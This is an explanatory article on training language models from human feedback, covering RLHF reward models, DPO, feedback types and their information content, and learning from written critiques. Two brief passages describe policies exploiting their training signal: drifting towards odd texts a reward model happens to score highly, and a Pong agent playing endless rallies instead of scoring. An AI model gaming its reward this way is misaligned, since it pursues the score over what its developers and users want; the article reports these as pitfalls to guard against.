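# Iterative Human Feedback for Language Models: Types of Feedback and Comparison with Preference-Based Training

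## What are iterative human feedback and preference-based training?

Iterative human feedback is a process in which a language model writes answers, people respond to them, and developers use the responses to change the model, then repeat the cycle with the changed model. People can score an answer, write a critique (what is wrong with it or how to improve it), supply a correction (an edited version of the answer), or continue the conversation in a way that shows whether the answer was useful. Preference-based training is a family of methods that rely on one kind of response, the preference comparison, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

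Iterative human feedback and preference-based training overlap, because "iterative" describes the schedule for collecting feedback and "preference" describes the type of judgement. Developers can collect comparisons in rounds, or collect critiques only once.

### How a language model answers, and what training changes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model is in effect a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Researchers call this rule a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning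 in which a system improves by trial and reward. They write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y when the prompt is x.

These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. Developers first set them by pretraining the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text well, but its continuation may not be a good answer to a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, federal funds for social services and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

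Fine-tuning trains a model further by adjusting its parameters in small steps, so that some answers become more probable and others less. The simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model example answers and raises the probability of each token in them. This teaches the model to imitate the examples, but doesn't show it which of its own answers are poor. Feedback methods supply that information. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning works token by token towards a specific text, while RLHF works on whole responses and also pushes the model away from bad ones. Both also affect answers to prompts outside the training examples, including those on which nobody gave feedback, because the same parameters produce every answer.

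### Learning from comparisons, step by step

Most later work starts from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team turned GPT-3, a pretrained model from OpenAI, into a set of instruction-following models called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling. Some of them wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This supervised fine-tuning produced a starting policy that could already answer questions in a reasonable format.

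The team then collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they showed a labeller four to nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

A policy generates too many answers during reinforcement learning for people to read them all. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score any answer. They took the supervised model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities and had the network output a single number instead, the score r(A) for an answer A.

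There is a difficulty here, because the labellers gave only rankings and never a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, closes the gap. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that a judge's choices reflect those strengths with some noise:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Chess Elo ratings work in much the same way. The difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

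Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.73. If the labeller chose A, the loss, which training tries to minimize, is −log 0.73, or 0.31, using natural logarithms. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The less likely choice also causes a larger adjustment to the score difference, proportional to 0.73 for B and 0.27 for A.

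The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same prediction as any other pair one point apart. A single score therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Fitting the model means estimating how much better A is from how often people choose it, because a single choice doesn't record the strength of the preference. If 73 in every 100 judges preferred A, the fitted difference would settle near 1, however strongly those judges felt.

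Disagreement among people also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. The labellers who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers correctly predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. The models had learned preferences that extended beyond the labellers they were trained on, though all the labellers worked through the same vendors.

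In the last step the policy writes answers to a further set of prompts, about 31,000 in this case and with no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left unchecked, this would drive the policy towards odd texts that the reward model happens to score highly, since a reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those it has seen. So the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀:

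average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For a single sampled answer A, the penalty is β log(π(A)/π₀(A)). If β is 0.1 and training has made A ten times as probable, the penalty is 0.1 × log(10) ≈ 0.23. If A scores 1.5, its net reward is 1.5 − 0.23 = 1.27.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. These figures reflect the combined effect of demonstrations and comparisons. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate demonstrations, which is a fairer measure of what the comparisons added. The judges were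 mainly the project's own labellers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, not to human values at large.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF as described above requires a second model and a reinforcement learning loop, and teams have found the loop expensive and sometimes unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to optimize the same objective without either. Their method, DPO, trains the policy on preference comparisons with a single loss.

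The derivation starts from a known exact formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting probabilities. In the example with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, a β of 1 multiplies the starting odds of A against B by about 2.7, while a β of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

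One can also read this relation in reverse. If the reward determines how far the best policy moves each answer's probability, then the movement reveals the reward:

r(A) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The extra term involves a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute in practice. But it is identical for two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What remains, with A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one, is the DPO loss:

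loss = −log sigmoid( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

At the start of training, the policy equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.63.

DPO removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning loop and the need to generate new answers during training. It keeps the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry assumption and a frozen copy of the starting policy. A reward model can score answers that no person has compared, whereas standard DPO learns only from the answers already in the dataset. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

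In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Lambert, reviewing several later comparisons, puts DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning. He adds that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and because the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### From scores to comparisons

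In earlier work, people scored a machine directly while it acted, rather than making comparisons. More than a decade before InstructGPT, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced a framework called TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. People used it to train a program to play Tetris by positive and negative reinforcement, with about ten minutes of practice and a session of about fifteen minutes. TAMER treats each score as an example of the reward for the move just made, fits what is in effect a small reward model to predict such scores, and then always takes the move with the highest prediction.

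TAMER assumes that a person's score depends on the action and not on how well the learner has been doing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares, and gave each step a score between −50 and 50. For two episodes the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third episode every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was not the shortest. The scores for the first step of that route varied with the dog's earlier behavior, averaging +9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched a passable dog and −10.8 from those who had watched a good dog.

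Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats a score as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the learner's current behaviour, and uses it directly to update the policy. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. The finding complicates storing and reusing scores, because praise for a weak learner's progress may be the wrong signal once that learner has improved.

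Direct scoring also takes a lot of human time. Learning a good policy for an Atari game may take thousands of hours of play, too many for a person to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare video clips one to two seconds long, then trained a reward model on those comparisons to score the agent's play in place of a person. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, without anyone writing a reward function for backflips.

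They asked for comparisons because, in their experience, people found it much easier to be consistent when choosing between two clips than when assigning numbers. Their controlled test replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true reward. Comparisons worked much better than scores on simulated robotics, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

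Comparisons also appealed to developers of language models because many people who could not write an excellent answer can recognise the better of two, so comparisons are often easier to obtain than expert demonstrations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also points out that a system that only imitates has trouble surpassing the people it copies. InstructGPT and ChatGPT then made preference-based training famous, and DPO, which takes pairs as its input, gave developers another reason to store feedback as pairs.

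Human judgments have since become optional in much of this work. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO-style training now contain judgments from a strong language model, although leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Preference training is also now usually one of several stages, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer form of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

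### What people supply, and how often they supply it

Anyone designing a feedback method has to decide what to ask of people and how often to collect new data. These two choices are largely independent, as the methods described so far show.

| Method | What people supply | When they supply it |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Scores for actions | While the agent acts |
| COACH | Scores for actions, relative to current behaviour | While the agent acts |
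| Christiano and colleagues | Choices between two clips | Throughout training |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Demonstrations, then rankings of answers | Mostly before reinforcement learning, with some rankings of later policies' answers |
| DPO, standard form | Choices between two answers | Once, before training |

Kaufmann and colleagues use "RLHF" for learning from almost any human signal, including critiques, corrections and implicit feedback, but in work on language models it usually means training against a reward model learned from comparisons. Neither definition specifies the number of rounds. Ouyang and colleagues note that the comparison and reinforcement learning steps can be repeated indefinitely, with new comparisons collected each time on the best current policy's outputs.

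*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) defines offline and online training. In offline training, the learner has a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a preference label. In online training, the current policy generates one answer in each round, another policy generates a second, and the resulting comparison is added to the dataset. Both settings use a choice between two answers, but they differ in when that choice is made and where the answers come from.

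Feedback data are on-policy if the current version of the model wrote the answers being judged, and off-policy if an older version or a different model wrote them. In a check on 2,000 prompts, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that every starting model tended to assign higher probabilities to its own answers than to answers from elsewhere. Labellers who compare off-policy answers may therefore be judging text that the model would hardly ever write. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), however, on-policy data cover only what the model actually produces, so they do little to bring out good behaviour that it rarely shows.

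"Online" is more ambiguous, since it can refer to new answers or to new human judgements. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) counts the original RLHF as online because the policy trains on its own samples, which is true even if people made all their comparisons months earlier and a frozen reward model does the scoring. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, used the word to mean that people kept labelling and the team kept retraining the reward model as the policy improved.

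Collecting fresh judgements during training, known as online data collection, helped with summarisation. Labellers preferred the online summariser to the offline one 71% of the time, but offline collection did about as well on tasks of matching a style. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

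Training can use new answers from a model without collecting new human judgements of them. In its RLHF stage, *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes prompts from a public dataset of human preferences but does not use the preference labels. The policy generates new answers to those prompts throughout training, so the answers are on-policy. An existing open reward model supplies every reward, and no person judges the answers during the run.

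## What kinds of feedback can people give, and how much does each tell the model?

People can respond to a flawed answer with anything from a single click to a full rewrite, and these responses differ in how much they reveal about what the person wanted. Suppose someone asks a language model why the sea has tides, and it writes:

Tides happen mainly because the Sun pulls on the sea. Its gravity is strongest on the side of Earth that faces it, so the water there bulges outwards. A second bulge forms on the far side. As Earth turns, most coasts pass through both bulges, giving two high tides a day.

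One of these 50 words is wrong. The Moon is the main cause of tides, and the Sun's effect is less than half as strong.

### One answer, eight kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What the person does | Purpose | Relative or absolute | Explicit or implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Presses thumbs down | Judge | Absolute | Explicit |
| Score | Gives the answer 4 out of 10 | Judge | Absolute | Explicit |
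| Comparison | Prefers a second answer, which names the Moon | Judge | Relative | Explicit |
| Demonstration | Writes a new answer from scratch | Instruct | Absolute | Explicit |
| Correction | Changes "Sun" to "Moon" | Instruct | Relative | Explicit |
| Critique | Writes "The Moon matters more than the Sun" | Judge and instruct | Absolute | Explicit |
| General description | Writes "Check the main cause and name it first" | Describe | Absolute | Explicit |
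| Unprompted reaction | Asks "Isn't it the Moon?" | None | Absolute | Implicit |

These categories come from *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions. Judging means assessing what the model did, instructing means supplying what it should have done, and describing means stating something more general, such as a rule. Relative feedback refers to two or more answers, and absolute feedback refers to one.

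The thumbs down and the score don't show where the mistake is, since a person who disliked the length or tone could give the same rating. The comparison is also ambiguous because the second answer may also be shorter or friendlier, and the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. The correction identifies the mistake and fixes it, but doesn't show how serious it was. The general description applies to answers the model hasn't written yet, but doesn't establish that this one is wrong. The reaction could be a complaint or a sincere question.

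Explicit feedback is feedback that a person gives deliberately. Metz and colleagues also count free text as implicit, since software has to interpret the words before it can use them. Their example is a sentiment classifier, which reduces a remark to −1, 0 or 1. It would turn the critique about the Moon into a −1 and discard what the critique said. The value of rich feedback therefore depends on both what the person wrote and the method that converts it into training data.

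The meaning of feedback also depends on whether someone asked for it. Chat users who choose to press a thumb are likely to be very pleased or very displeased, so their votes mean something different from those of a paid labeller who must rate every answer. Silence is weak evidence of approval when people are free to object.

### Feedback as a choice among options

A developer who collects several of these signals needs a way to combine them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every piece of feedback as a choice. The person picks from a set of options, each option corresponds to some behaviour by the machine, and better behaviour makes the option more likely:

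P(choosing c) = exp(β × r(c)) / the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all options c′

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c leads to, according to what the person wants. The number β measures how reliably people pick the best option, and is different from the β that weights the KL penalty in RLHF. At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

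In a comparison, the options are the two answers on the screen. With β set to 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF. In a correction, the options are all the edits the person could have made, including no edit at all, even though nobody lists them.

The tides answer shows how this makes the two comparable. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the person cares about correct physics or only about readable text. The person can replace any of the 50 words with any of 1,000 candidates, which makes 50,000 possible edits. One edit replaces the Sun with the Moon, 99 are harmless, and 49,900 produce nonsense. The original and the harmless edits have a reward of 0, and the nonsense edits have a reward of −10. The Moon edit has a reward of 2 if the person wants correct physics and 0 if they only want readable text.

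At β = 1, a person who wants correct physics picks the Moon version over the original with probability 0.88, and a person who only wants readable text picks it with probability 0.5. Seeing that choice raises the odds that the person cares about physics by a factor of 0.88/0.5, or about 1.8. If the person can make any correction they like, the probabilities of the Moon edit are 0.067 and 0.0097, so seeing it raises the odds by a factor of about 7. At β = 3, which describes a more careful person, the factor is about 2 for the comparison and about 81 for the correction. The comparison's factor can't exceed 2 in this example because someone indifferent to physics picks the Moon version half the time.

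Other kinds of feedback need more interpretation. People's praise depends on what they expected, as with the virtual dog, so Jeon and colleagues read a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the observed one. The learner may never see what the person expected, though. Jeon and colleagues read an instruction as a choice among the things the person could have said. For example, a robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

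Jeon and colleagues warn that wherever the options are implicit, a wrong guess about them leads to wrong conclusions about the person. For example, someone who changes "Sun" to "Moon" and stops there may never have considered rewording the last sentence. A method that counts every edit not made as an edit rejected would conclude that the person approved of that sentence, even if they were only in a hurry.

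### Counting the bits

Information theory puts a ceiling on what any such choice can convey. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely, and a choice among N options conveys at most log₂ N bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) contains a proof of this limit for a developer who picks the best of several finished training runs, where choosing among eight runs adds at most three bits. The same arithmetic applies to feedback on answers:

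| Feedback | Number of options | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 |
| Replacing one of 50 words with one of 1,000 candidates | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| Writing 50 words, with 1,000 candidates for each | 1,000⁵⁰ | 498 |

Counting training examples can mislead. The ranking produces six pairs but carries at most 4.6 bits, because some pairs follow from others (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C).

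Actual feedback falls well below these ceilings. Only information about the person's goal helps the model, and much of what people write reflects something else. The useful part is the uncertainty about what the person will do, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the goal were already known. Suppose someone replaces a word and picks at random among eight equally good synonyms. That choice accounts for 3 of the 15.6 bits and reveals nothing about what the person wants, so at most 12.6 are useful. A demonstration loses far more bits this way, because the writer had to choose one of a great many good ways to explain tides.

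Feedback also can't provide more useful information than the model has left to learn. If the only open question is whether the person wants a long or short answer, and both are equally likely, even a 50-word demonstration can provide at most 1 bit of useful information.

Mistakes lower the figure further. Suppose each of two answers is equally likely to be the better one, and people choose wrongly 20% of the time. The uncertainty left after seeing the choice is

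−0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits

so the comparison conveys 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits. If independent mistakes explained all the disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers, who agreed 72.6% of the time, each labeller would be wrong in about 16% of comparisons, and each comparison would convey about 0.36 bits. Some of the disagreement was probably a real difference in taste, so this is a rough guide.

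The error rate depends on the pair being compared as well as on the person. In the choice formula with β = 1, a 20% error rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1.4. If the difference is only 0.5, people choose wrongly 38% of the time and the comparison conveys about 0.04 bits. Errors also make scores less informative. If a rater is equally likely to give the intended score, one point more or one point less, the score loses about 1.6 of its 3.3 bits.

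By these calculations, corrections and demonstrations give the model more information per item. The calculations leave out labelling time, which matters when a labeller can make several comparisons in the time it takes to write one good answer.

### A proof that favours comparisons

A proof from July 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that unlimited comparisons narrow down a person's goal more than unlimited corrections, demonstrations or emergency stops, in which a person halts the machine partway.

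Larian and colleagues study a learner that moves through an environment such as a grid. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of known features, such as contact with lava, and the learner has to work out the weights. They assume people never make mistakes, so each judgement rules out every set of weights that contradicts it. They measure how informative a kind of feedback is by how many sets of weights remain possible after it.

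If we treat a correction as a single comparison between the learner's path and a better one from the same starting point, then someone who made every possible comparison would have ranked all the paths, and corrections could add nothing. Comparisons can also rank paths with different starting points, which corrections never do, so they can tell the model strictly more.

For a language model, the starting point is the prompt. The advantage of comparisons over corrections in the proof requires labellers to compare answers to different prompts, such as an explanation of tides and a recipe for soup. Normally, they compare only answers to the same prompt. Each comparison then corresponds to a possible correction of the worse answer into the better one, so unlimited amounts of either kind of feedback would leave the same set of possible goals.

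The proof also assumes unlimited feedback, and the order changes when feedback is scarce. Larian and colleagues compared budgets of 1 to 20 items of feedback in one small grid. Demonstrations ruled out the most goals at every budget. Comparisons came close with 15 or more items, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off after ruling out far fewer goals. Corrections did poorly because, as before, each was counted as a single comparison. Under the choice formula, a faultless editor who makes the Moon edit has also passed over 49,999 other edits, each of which adds its own constraint on the goal.

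Jeon and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in simulated grids. Demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback to request at the start, when the learner had little information. Comparisons became more informative later, when the learner had to make fine distinctions.

Which items people judge can matter more than the kind of feedback they give. When Larian and colleagues drew feedback at random from grids containing lava, emergency stops taught the learner more than comparisons. The stops clustered just before the lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. When an algorithm chose the grids and the items, every kind of feedback brought the learner close to the best possible behaviour on new grids. Even unlimited feedback in one grid could leave the goal unclear in another if the first grid never required a choice between the features that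 mattered in the second.

### The case for feedback in words

A critique isn't chosen from a short list of options, so it is harder to calculate how much the model can learn from it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that tries something, reads a comment on it and tries again, without ever seeing its reward. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and drops those that the comments contradict.

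The transfer eluder dimension measures how hard it is to learn from feedback. It is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each new attempt's reward can still be uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. A low number means each comment removes a lot of uncertainty about rewards.

The main example is a hidden solution with L steps and S possible choices at each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column shows the scale for five steps with ten choices each, leaving out constant factors.

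| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The right version of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | A constant | 1 |

If feedback says only whether the final answer is right or wrong, the learner may have to try every combination of steps. A comment that locates the first mistake lets it solve the steps one at a time. On such problems, learning from language can be exponentially faster than learning from reward.

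The gap arises because a verdict of right or wrong conveys little information when the outcome is predictable. It conveys 1 bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. The first guess among 100,000 solutions almost certainly fails, so the verdict on it conveys about 0.0002 bits. Naming the first wrong step conveys about 0.5 bits.

The result compares language feedback only with a pass-or-fail reward. Preference comparisons can do much better than the first row. If a judge always prefers the attempt with more correct steps before its first mistake, the learner could compare the ten choices for step one two at a time, keeping the winner each time, and find the right one in nine comparisons. Five steps would take 45 comparisons, which is about as good as being told where the first mistake is, but still far worse than having someone correct it.

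Xu and colleagues also prove that language feedback is no harder to learn from than reward, as long as the comments distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would. The proof assumes that the learner can tell whether a comment contradicts a hypothesis, and that the comments don't systematically favour a wrong hypothesis. In practice, a language model has to make that judgement about each comment, and they leave open how reliably current models can.

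An approximate version of the algorithm scored higher than ordinary step-by-step prompting when tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the games Battleship and Minesweeper. The feedback came from the games, not from people, and the model's parameters stayed fixed. Training a model on critiques is a further problem because the model must later produce the better answer without a critique to read.

Software can also misread a comment. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) presents a method that tests what it extracts from a comment before relying on it. On a film recommendation task that allowed 60 attempts, the method found an acceptable answer 86% of the time, compared with 48% for the best competing prompting method.

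### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Feedback with more information per item does not necessarily produce a better policy. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained separate reward models on six kinds of feedback, then used each model to train a policy. Programs generated all the feedback in ten control environments: six simulated bodies learning to move, one robot arm and three driving tasks. The experiments involved no people or language models.

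For most kinds of feedback, the data covered 10,000 segments of behaviour, each up to 50 steps long. The programs used the true reward to score segments from 1 to 10 and to compare them. For corrections, expert policies replayed a segment from the same starting state, and the programs kept the replays that did better. The same replays served as demonstrations. General descriptions were 10,000 clusters of similar situations and actions, each with its average reward, and the sixth kind of feedback compared clusters with each other.

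Descriptions and comparisons between clusters generally gave the best policies, though demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the experts. In others, such as the swimming task and a four-legged walker, every kind produced policies much worse than those trained on the true reward.

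The strong result for descriptions needs some caution because each description attached a number to a specific kind of situation, which is far more precise than a remark like "Check the main cause and name it first". Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions this precise would be hard to collect from people. They also used a similar number of items for each kind of feedback, although a person would need much longer to make 10,000 corrections than 10,000 comparisons.

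Metz and colleagues then added random errors of increasing size to the feedback. Reward models trained on scores and comparisons lost the most accuracy, while those trained on descriptions lost less. Moderate errors made the reward model worse but sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections. They suspect that the errors mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality, which made the reward model focus on clear differences.

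Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback worked as well as the best single kind for a running robot, but no better than a typical single kind for a two-legged walker.

The accuracy of a reward model did not reliably predict how well the resulting policy performed. On the four-legged walker, the learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward, but the policies performed poorly. On a simulated humanoid, the correlations were lower, but the policies performed nearly as well as the experts, notably with demonstrations. A kind of feedback that gives a more accurate reward model may therefore give a worse policy, so developers have to train the policy and test its behaviour to find out which feedback works.

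## How is written criticism turned into training?

Training a language model makes some texts more probable and others less, but a written critique doesn't directly show which texts to change or by how much. A score can serve as a reward as it is, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns a comparison into a loss. A critique of an explanation of tides, such as "The Moon matters more than the Sun", can't be used in either way. If developers simply raised the probability of that sentence, the model would learn to write the critique rather than the better explanation the person wanted.

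Developers can turn written criticism into training in three main ways. They can have a model rewrite the answer to follow the critique, then train the policy to give the rewritten answer to the original question. They can train the policy to predict the critique from the question and the answer, so that it learns to recognise the mistake. Or they can use critiques to build a better reward model and train the policy on its scores.

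### Training on refinements

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, set out a method of the rewriting kind called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). For computer programs, one round has five steps:

1. The policy writes programs for a set of tasks. Software runs them against tests and keeps the ones that fail.
2. A person writes a critique of a failed program.
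3. A refinement model reads the task, the failed program and the critique, and writes new versions.
4. Software tests these refinements and discards any that fail.
5. Developers fine-tune the policy to produce the surviving refinements from the task description alone.

In one task, the policy had to write a function, `sum_every_other`, that adds every other number in a list, starting with the first. Its program returned `sum(lst)`, the total of the whole list. The critique was that the program added every element, and it included a suggestion to take the list in steps of two before summing. The refinement returned `sum(lst[::2])`. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the original program gives 10 and the refinement gives 1 + 3 = 4.

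The fine-tuning in step 5 leaves out the faulty program and the critique, because neither will be available when a user makes a request. Summaries have no test suite, so when the team applied ILF to them, it used a language model to pick the refinement that best followed the critique.

### What ILF approximates

Chen and colleagues derive ILF from an ideal policy that gives each answer x a probability based on its reward R(x):

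π\*(x) = exp(β × R(x)) / the sum of exp(β × R(x′)) over all answers x′

This has the same form as the earlier formula for feedback as a choice, and a larger β again favours the best options. If programs that pass their tests get a reward of 1 and those that fail get 0, a β of 5 makes each passing program about 148 times as probable as each failing one.

Training aims to minimise KL(π\*, π), the divergence of the trained policy π from the ideal policy π\*. Since π\* is fixed, this means maximising the average log π(x) over answers x drawn from π\*, which is supervised fine-tuning on those answers.

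Nobody can draw examples from π\*, because that would require scoring every possible program. Importance sampling instead draws answers from another distribution, q, and weights each one by π\*(x)/q(x) to correct for answers that q produces too often or too rarely. This works badly if q rarely produces good answers, because most samples then count for almost nothing. Critiques provide a better q. When the policy fails, a person explains what went wrong and the refinement model corrects the answer, so a larger share of the samples are good.

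The weights depend on q(x), which the team can't compute, so they assume it is about the same for every refinement. They also assume a large β, which puts nearly all the weight on the best refinement for each task. The loss then becomes −log π(best refinement), which is step 5. Both assumptions are rough, and keeping only one refinement per task loses some of the variety that the ideal policy would have.

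### A small experiment with code

The code experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open model from 2022 that is far weaker than current ones. The model wrote 30 programs for each of 974 beginner Python tasks, and for 321 tasks all 30 failed.

Paid annotators criticised failed programs and corrected them with as few edits as they could. After quality checks, the team had 195 triples, each with a failed program, a critique and a correction. A triple took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

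The team tested whether the model could use a critique. With one worked example in its prompt, the model repaired a failed program within ten attempts 13.8% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the critique belonged to a different program. The model was therefore using the critiques, though not well. The team fine-tuned a copy on triples from 44 tasks to serve as the refinement model. This copy found at least one working refinement for 61% of 128 other tasks, which gave 78 examples for training the policy.

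| What the policy trained on | One attempt passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26% | 59% |
| Reference programs from the dataset | 22% | 63% |
| Corrections written by people | 33% | 68% |
| ILF refinements | 36% | 68% |
| Refinements with critiques by InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |

The test had only 100 tasks, so the three-point lead over human corrections could be due to chance. The 14-point lead over reference programs is less likely to be. ILF also relied partly on human corrections, because its refinement model was trained on them.

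In the last row, InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the refinements, given two worked examples. Its critiques were wrong more often than the human ones and covered fewer of the bugs. Chen and colleagues expected this gap to shrink as models improved, and most later experiments use model-written critiques.

### Why a model's own refinements may teach better

The reference programs were correct, but training on them lowered the single-attempt pass rate from 26% to 22%. Chen and colleagues suspect that these programs were too different from what the model would write.

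They tested this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions were, on average, no better than choosing each token from 100 equally likely ones. Perplexities of that size were more common among the reference programs than among the refinements or corrections. To make an unfamiliar program likely, training has to change the model's usual naming, layout and method as well as the part that was wrong. A refinement can keep the usual style and method and change only the faulty part, which in sum_every_other was five characters.

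The human corrections fit this explanation, since annotators kept their edits small. But the evidence is only correlational, because the experiment didn't vary how familiar the programs were while keeping everything else the same.

### Why the first answer can stay the same

ILF discards failed refinements in step 4, so the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning can also use failures, by making them less probable. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with critiques. The policy answers a question, a critic writes a critique, and the policy answers again with the question, its first answer and the critique in the prompt. Both answers receive a reward.

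One approach is to train the policy to maximize reward over the two answers. This teaches it to use critiques well, but most users want a good first answer and have no critique to offer. Let x₀ be the question alone, and x₁ the question with the first answer and the critique added. When a second answer succeeds, training raises its probability given x₁ but doesn't directly raise it given x₀. A model could learn to name the Moon whenever a critique mentions it, but still attribute tides to the Sun when given only the question.

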